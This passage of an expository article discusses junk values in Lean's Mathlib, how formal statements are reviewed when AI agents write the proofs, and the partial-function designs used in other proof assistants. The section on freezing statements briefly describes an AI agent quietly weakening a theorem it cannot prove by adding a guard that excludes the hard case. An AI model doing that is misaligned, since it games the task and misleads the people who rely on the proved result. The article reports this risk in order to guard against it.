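These techniques help only if someone notices which operations need them. Clason and colleagues point out that a reviewer must know the junk value of every function in a formal statement to read it correctly. The reference most people have at hand is Voss's guide on the Lean community's website, which he wrote in May 2025, partly in response to Jason Rute's remark that someone should warn AI researchers about Lean's traps and errors in benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues now refer benchmark authors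 to it for the errors that even a minimal automatic check should flag. Julian Berman proposed that the guide list, next to each partial function, the condition that makes an input legitimate, which would tell authors what guard to write as well as which functions need one.

Voss's guide and Ammanamanchi and colleagues both warn about the `autoImplicit` setting. When it is on, Lean can silently treat a mistyped name as a new variable. A guard with a typo can then apply to a variable that occurs nowhere else, leaving the real denominator unguarded. With the setting off, Lean reports an error instead. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also advise authors to record the versions of Lean and Mathlib a benchmark was written for. Definitions change, so a statement that depends on a junk value could mean something different after an update.

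AutoIP has a stricter policy than Mathlib. Clason and colleagues aim to introduce no new junk values by defining each function only on its natural domain, and they add hypotheses to rule out the junk values in Mathlib. This makes proofs longer, but they consider that unimportant because AI agents write the proofs. The argument is weaker for people who write proofs by hand, because Mathlib's conventions save them real work.

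To make review manageable, Clason and colleagues keep each formal statement in its own file, separate from the proofs, and link it to the informal version in a document they call the blueprint. Each statement has a record of whether the two versions match and whether an author or an AI agent compared them. The record also contains hashes, short fingerprints computed from both versions and the definitions they depend on. If any of these texts changes, the record expires and someone has to compare the versions again, but a change to the proof does not make the record expire.

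According to the records, AI agents have compared all of the roughly 200 entries, but the authors had reviewed only 25 of the 51 theorems stated in AutoIP's own Lean code. They had reviewed all 22 definitions that construct new objects, a sensible priority because one faulty definition can affect many theorems. A reviewer needs to know the mathematics and be able to read Lean statements, but doesn't need to know how to write Lean proofs.

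A project with a few main results can state them in a short separate file, which leaves a reviewer much less to check. The formal proof in *The exponent 3/4 for the exceptional sets of the equations K/n=1/x+1/y+1/z* has 25,504 lines, but a separate file of 122 lines restates the main theorems for readers who want to check them. For *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one*, the AI system AxiomProver put the formal statement in one file and the proof in another, and a separate program confirmed that the proof establishes that statement. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the mathematics, since AxiomProver wrote both files.

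### Freezing the statement before the proof

Scott Armstrong, a mathematician who uses AI agents to formalize research papers, settles the important statements before proof work starts. Proofs can remain unfinished at this stage, but definitions must be complete and may not introduce junk values. The author approves a small set of key statements, which the agents may not change afterwards. If one turns out to be wrong, they must propose a new version for approval. Armstrong published his instructions to the agents in October 2026, and Clason and colleagues compare them with their own practice.

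Freezing prevents an agent from quietly weakening a statement that it cannot prove, for example by adding a guard that excludes the difficult case. Armstrong's agents must also justify every hypothesis as part of the source text, part of setting up the types, or a correction the author has approved. This should expose unnecessary guards, but it is less useful for finding missing ones, because the agents only have to justify hypotheses that are present.

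Clason and colleagues instead reviewed AutoIP's statements after the agents had proved them. This avoided spending time on statements that later changed, but some poor design choices went unnoticed until much of the library depended on them. Repairing one definition took the agents several hours of computing. Clason and colleagues think freezing statements matters less for a textbook library, where few results depend on any one statement, than for a research paper, where a long chain of lemmas leads to one main theorem.

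Approving a statement before it is proved doesn't catch errors that the author misses when reading it. If Tao had approved the inequality in advance with the exponent 3/2, which had looked right to him, AlphaProof would have proved the same wrong statement. An author who approves statements in advance therefore still has reason to reread any that turn out to be unexpectedly easy to prove.

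## Would partial functions remove the problem?

Guards and reviews work only if someone notices that a statement needs one. A library could instead refuse to let an author write a/b without showing that b is not 0. Many newcomers ask for this. Srinivas (2023), in *junk values*, was puzzled that Lean accepts

```
example : 12^3 - (10^3 + 9^3) = 0 := rfl
```

although 12³ is 1728 and 10³ + 9³ is 1729. He asked why subtraction does not require a proof that the second number is no greater than the first. A function that has a value on only some inputs of its type is called *partial*. Designers of proof assistants have found several ways to get partial functions or something close to them, and each blocks different shortcuts at a different cost.

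### Division that takes a proof

The most direct design gives division a/b a third argument, a proof that b ≠ 0. According to Paulson, Nicolaas de Bruijn pioneered the idea in AUTOMATH, a proof language from the late 1960s, and quickly found that the value of a/b must not depend on which proof the user supplies. Lean meets this requirement because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

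If division required a proof that the denominator is nonzero, Lean would reject "some real x satisfies 1/x = 0" until the author added the guard x ≠ 0. Lean would also have rejected the formal statement of Erdős Problem 480, because its misplaced guard m ≠ 0 does not prove that n ≠ 0. If the function that lists the divisors of n also required a proof of n ≠ 0, Lean would have rejected `algebra_56552` too.

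The trouble starts when someone simplifies an expression. Suppose a proof contains a/(x · 1), and h is the proof that x · 1 ≠ 0. Lean's `rw` command replaces an expression with an equal one, so it should be able to turn x · 1 into x:

```
div a (x * 1) h   -- h proves x * 1 ≠ 0
div a x h         -- rejected: div now needs a proof of x ≠ 0
```

The command changes the number but leaves h as a proof about x · 1. Lean then reports a common error, "motive is not type correct", which Huỳnh (2021) asked about in *what does motive is not type correct mean*. Mario Carneiro, a logician who contributes to Mathlib, replied that in Lean an object of type P does not automatically have type Q, even if one can prove P = Q. Someone has to convert it explicitly.

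Lemmas also become clumsier. The law 1/(xy) = (1/x)(1/y) needs a proof of xy ≠ 0 for the left side and proofs of x ≠ 0 and y ≠ 0 for the right. One of Rocq's real-number libraries works this way, and its version of this law takes all three proofs as arguments. The library also needs a separate lemma to show that equal numbers have equal inverses, whereas Mathlib users can show this by ordinary rewriting. In the discussion that Voss started, Eric Wieser added that a library often needs two versions of each lemma, one for rewriting in each direction, because the two sides contain different proofs.

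Meiburg and colleagues say that Lean's users now generally prefer junk values because of these rewriting problems. That reason is weaker now that Mathlib has a command, `rw!`, that converts the proofs during a rewrite. In the example, it would turn h into a proof of x ≠ 0. Since Lean doesn't distinguish between proofs of the same statement, the conversion causes no further problems.

Conversions of data cause more trouble than conversions of proofs. In Carneiro's example, a rewrite changes the type of the numbers in the sum (a + b) + y. The expression then contains a conversion around a + b, so the associative law no longer matches it. Mathlib's contributors had this problem with chain complexes, which are sequences of groups A₀, A₁, A₂, … with a map from each group to the next. They experimented with a definition that has a map from every A_i to every A_j, most of them junk. Buzzard described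 this as the lesser of two evils.

Someone also has to find the proofs. Buzzard noted in the discussion with Voss that mathematicians see at once that √(x² + 1) is nonzero, or that xy is nonzero when x and y are, but that automating such proofs looked hard. Winston Yin suggested that Lean could collect these goals for later and let the user carry on. Carneiro thought it was wishful to expect this not to interrupt the user's work.

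### Restricted types and optional results

The proof can also be bundled with the divisor. Mathlib has a second division sign, `/ₚ`, whose divisor must be a unit, which for real numbers means a nonzero number packaged with its inverse. Given a proof `hx` that x ≠ 0, one writes 2/x as `2 /ₚ Units.mk0 x hx`. This rules out division by zero, but the expression still contains the proof, so rewriting x can fail as before. The sum of two units x and y can be 0, so 1/(x + y) needs a new proof that x + y ≠ 0.

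Another design accepts the same inputs but changes the output type. In Lean, a result of type `Option ℕ` is either `some k`, for a natural number k, or `none`. In the thread that Inoue started, Kenny Lau defined a division with this result type that returns `none` when the divisor is 0 or the division leaves a remainder. It gives `some 2` for 10/5 and `none` for both 10/0 and 10/4, so it catches rounding as well as division by zero. Lau asked people not to put it in Mathlib.

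Yury Kudryashov proposed in October 2025 that someone build a separate layer of this kind on top of Mathlib. He wanted equations in it to mean what they mean in school, that both sides are defined and equal. Requiring both sides to be defined is essential. With Lean's ordinary equality, "some real x satisfies 2/x = 3/x" would still be true, because both sides are `none` at x = 0.

Lau objected that every formula would have to handle optional values, and that even < would need a new definition. He then showed that the idea can work by using `Part`, a type that pairs a value with the condition under which it exists, to prove in one line that √(x/(x − 1)) is defined exactly when x ≤ 0 or x > 1. Mathlib's usual square root and division cannot express that claim, because they return a value for every x. Kudryashov thought the layer would also need a command that translates its statements back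 into ordinary Mathlib. He thought almost any project to formalize a nice theorem was more important than building it.

`Part` caused problems in Mathlib. In 2024, `multiplicity`, which finds the highest power of a that divides b, returned a `Part` value because the power can be unbounded. In *Avoiding "motive is not type correct" with `PartENat`*, Weber (2024) had a proof that the multiplicity was 0 but could not substitute 0 for it. The function that extracted the number also took a procedure for deciding whether the number existed, and that procedure still referred to the old expression. Another user found a workaround, but Yaël Dillies called `multiplicity` broken and said that this was why nobody used it.

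Optional results can also produce odd theorems. James Hanson's *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* includes one about `Nat.psub`, Mathlib's partial subtraction, which returns `none` when the true difference is negative. Mathlib builds the extended natural numbers from the same optional type and uses `none` for ∞, so one can prove in Lean that 2 − 3, with this subtraction, equals ∞. This is unlikely to come up by accident, because one has to read the result as an extended natural number, but it shows that `none` is also a value one can prove things about.

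### A value nobody knows

Voss proposed keeping division total but hiding the value of a/0. Lean's keyword `opaque` allows this by introducing a constant whose definition proofs cannot use. If u(a) denotes the hidden value of a/0, then choosing x = 0 no longer proves that some real x satisfies 1/x = 0, because nobody can show that u(1) = 0. Similarly, choosing k = 0 no longer proves that every natural number n has a k with n/k = k.

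The unconditional laws would also be lost. If u(a) is the arbitrary value of a/0, then at c = 0 the law (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c becomes u(a + b) = u(a) + u(b), which is unprovable. Natural-number subtraction would lose the rule that a − b ≤ c exactly when a ≤ c + b, because taking c = 0 shows that the rule forces a − b to be 0 whenever a < b. Junyan Xu cited this rule as a useful property that an arbitrary value would destroy.

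Even if the value of x/0 is hidden, some facts about it can still be proved. Gabriel Ebner pointed out that if all operations share one hidden value, x/0 equals the remainder x % 0, so each operation needs its own. Even then, (a/b)² + 1 > 0 holds for every b, and x/0 = x/0 holds because everything equals itself. The second fact still allows some unintended proofs. For example, no nonzero x satisfies 1/x = 1/(2x), but x = 0 does, because 2 · 0 = 0 makes both sides 1/0.

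A hidden value can also leave a statement with no proof and no disproof. Suppose `algebra_56552` used an unknown finite set S as the divisors of 0. Its hypothesis at n = 0 would be that the values a_d for d in S add up to 1. All the values from a₁ onwards are at least 2, so this is possible only if S = {0} and a₀ = 1. In that case the conclusion fails, because 0 does not divide 1. For any other S, the hypotheses contradict each other and the theorem holds vacuously. Because S cannot be determined, a prover could neither prove nor refute the theorem. The shortcut would no longer yield a proof, but a prover that searches for disproofs, as AlphaProof does, would no longer expose errors of this kind.

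### Logics with undefined terms

In a *free logic*, an expression such as 1/0 can be undefined, and a formula can state whether an expression is defined. Paulson mentions IMPS, a proof assistant from the 1990s, and a system that Dana Scott published in 1977. In a free logic, x = x typically holds only when x is defined, so 1/0 = 1/0 is false and its negation is true.

This blocks the shortcut for 1/x = 1/(2x) but creates one for negated claims. For example, "Some real x satisfies 1/x ≠ 1/x" becomes provable with x = 0. The table compares four designs on claims written without guards. The entries follow from the definitions and each system's usual notion of equality.

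| Claim about real numbers | Mathlib | Optional result | Unspecified value | Free logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some x satisfies 1/x = 0 | True | False | Undecided | False |
| Some x satisfies 1/x = 1/(2x) | True | True | True | False |
| Some x satisfies 1/x ≠ 1/x | False | False | False | True |
| Every x satisfies x/x = 1 | False | False | Undecided | False |
| (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c for all a, b, c | True | True | Undecided | False |

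Division that takes a proof is missing because an author could not write any of these claims without adding a guard.

Paulson finds it more natural to keep x = x true for every term. He suspects that free logics never caught on because definedness is seldom an issue in practice, yet anyone using a free logic has to deal with it constantly. He is more critical of logics with a third truth value for undefined statements, because using them means losing classical reasoning for what he sees as little benefit.

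### What other proof assistants do

Isabelle/HOL combines two of these designs. Division by zero gives 0, but under the approach Paulson describes, the limit of a divergent sequence is unspecified. The sum of the harmonic series is then unknown, so nobody can prove that it is less than 1.

Rocq's libraries handle division by zero differently. In the mailing-list thread *Adventures in Formalization 4*, Dominic Mulligan reported in 2015 that Rocq's standard real numbers left 1/0 unknown. The documentation now mentions "the convenient choice that the inverse of 0 is 0". Another library requires a proof that a number is nonzero before inverting it. That library is for constructive mathematics, where one cannot in general decide whether a real number is 0, so the inverse cannot be defined by cases. For integers, Rocq sets a/0 to 0. In *Division and Mod by 0*, Tiwari thought a precondition would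 make more sense. Someone replied that they agreed in principle, but noted that automation can use lemmas more easily when they apply to every value.

Agda's division takes a proof that the divisor is not 0, but the user has to supply it only if Agda can't find it automatically. PVS restricts the divisor's type to the nonzero numbers. When a user writes a theorem, PVS generates the conditions that the restriction requires, and the user has to prove them. This is close to what Yin wanted for Lean, and it applies to statements as well as proofs.

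HOL4, a relative of Isabelle/HOL, has added values for some undefined expressions and removed them for others. In an earlier HOL, tfm (1990) specified division and remainder for natural numbers only when the divisor is positive, and many of the theorems listed with them assume 0 < n or a condition that implies it, such as r < n. HOL (2024) set n/0 to 0 and the remainder of n on division by 0 to n, so that a new tool for fast calculation would match other systems. For the extended real numbers, HOL (2021) removed the values of ∞ − ∞ and similar expressions, calling the old definitions wrong, and theorems about sums of these numbers then needed an extra condition.

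### Is it worth changing Mathlib?

A week before publishing his defence of 1/0 = 0, Buzzard (2020) asked in *37* whether division by zero could instead return a special value called "junk" that belongs to every type. Voss gave up his own proposal by the end of the discussion he had started, but he remained wary of 1/0 = 0 in programs, which he would rather have crash. In January 2026 he wrote in Inoue's thread that the real justification for the convention is technological, because theorem provers cannot yet handle partial functions conveniently. Hanson objected in the same thread to the claim that nothing in mathematics is undefined, since mathematicians use the notion all the time. But he grants in his collection that the convention behind Mathlib's value for ζ(1) seems to be considered best practice.

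Patrick Johnson made the strongest case for change in the discussion with Voss. He argued that a proof assistant should also prevent people from proving results they do not want, and that he would not trust a formal theorem with division in its statement. Buzzard replied that he could define a division that takes a proof that the denominator is nonzero, state the theorem with it, and then prove the theorem by discarding those proofs and using Mathlib's division. The result would satisfy Johnson, although the argument would be the same. Partial division therefore adds assurance only by rejecting statements that lack a guard.

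One could use partial functions to test statements without changing the library. Carneiro proposed the rule that a statement should still compile if its division were partial. Wieser thought this too strict, because (x/x) · x = x is true for every x in Lean, and a reader who assumes the guard x ≠ 0 merely gets a weaker theorem than the one proved. The automatic checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues come close to Carneiro's rule, and they produce false alarms, as one would expect from Wieser's example.

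### The Moore–Penrose inverse

Junk values do not always make proofs shorter. AutoIP needed the Moore–Penrose inverse, which is used for equations Tx = y that may have no solution or many. It returns the shortest vector x among those that bring Tx as close as possible to y. In an infinite-dimensional space there may be no such x, because the distance from Tx to y can approach a lower limit without reaching it.

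The AI agents that wrote AutoIP's code first defined the inverse for every y, with 0 as the default:

```
if h : ∃ x, IsMinimumNorm T y x then h.choose else 0
```

The inverse is linear on its proper domain, but this function, which returns 0 everywhere else, is not linear on the whole space. Suppose y is in the domain and its inverse is not 0, and z is outside the domain. Then y + z is also outside, so the function returns 0 for y + z. But its values at y and z add up to the inverse of y, which is not 0. Clason and colleagues report that they therefore had to assume that y is in the domain and derive the same facts again every time they used the function.

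The current version is a partially defined linear map, which consists of a subspace and a linear map on it. Clason and colleagues blame the first version partly on their own text, which did not clearly state that the inverse is a linear map. An AI reviewer had accepted that version. The problem does not arise in finite dimensions, because the domain is the whole space. Tau Ceti, a library that AI agents review, defines the inverse in that case as an ordinary linear map.

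If longer proofs matter little once AI agents write them, as Clason and colleagues hold, the main argument for junk values loses much of its force, since it is about the labour of writing proofs. Reading is another matter, because proof arguments also appear in statements. AutoIP's theorem about Tikhonov regularization contains this expression:

```
spectralReg hs tikhonovFilter (tikhonovFilter_exists_bound_on_spectrum hs) α y
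```

The part in parentheses is a proof that a certain function is bounded. A reviewer who recognizes it as a proof can skip it, because any other proof would give the same value.

### Errors that would remain

In Tao's project, the faulty exponent 3/2 would have passed even if division required a proof that the divisor is not 0, and the result would still have been rounded down to 1. Of the designs above, only a division like Lau's, which rejects remainders, would have caught the mistake. Wieser thought that 5/2 = 2 ought to upset mathematicians far more than 5/0 = 0. Martin Dvořák disagreed because rounding, unlike a value for division by zero, is familiar from programming languages. Johan Commelin replied that most mathematicians neither know nor care what programming languages do.

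Partial functions would also not reveal a missing hypothesis when every operation has its ordinary value. The problem about 997 points would still lack the condition that the points are distinct, and the CombiBench problem would still allow a period of 0. The definition of polynomial growth would still include n = 0, and Erdős Problem 918 would still lack "at most".

Even when a partial function forces the author to act, the author can choose the wrong repair. Partial subtraction would have rejected 7^k − 3^n, but the easiest way to meet its requirement is to add the hypothesis 3^n ≤ 7^k, which excludes the problem's only solution. A dimension function that required a finite-dimensional space would also have rejected AutoIP's lemma about perpendicular vectors, and the agents could have met the requirement by assuming V is finite-dimensional. The lemma would then have covered no more cases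 than before, but a reviewer could have seen the restriction in the statement without knowing what `Module.finrank` returns for an infinite-dimensional space.
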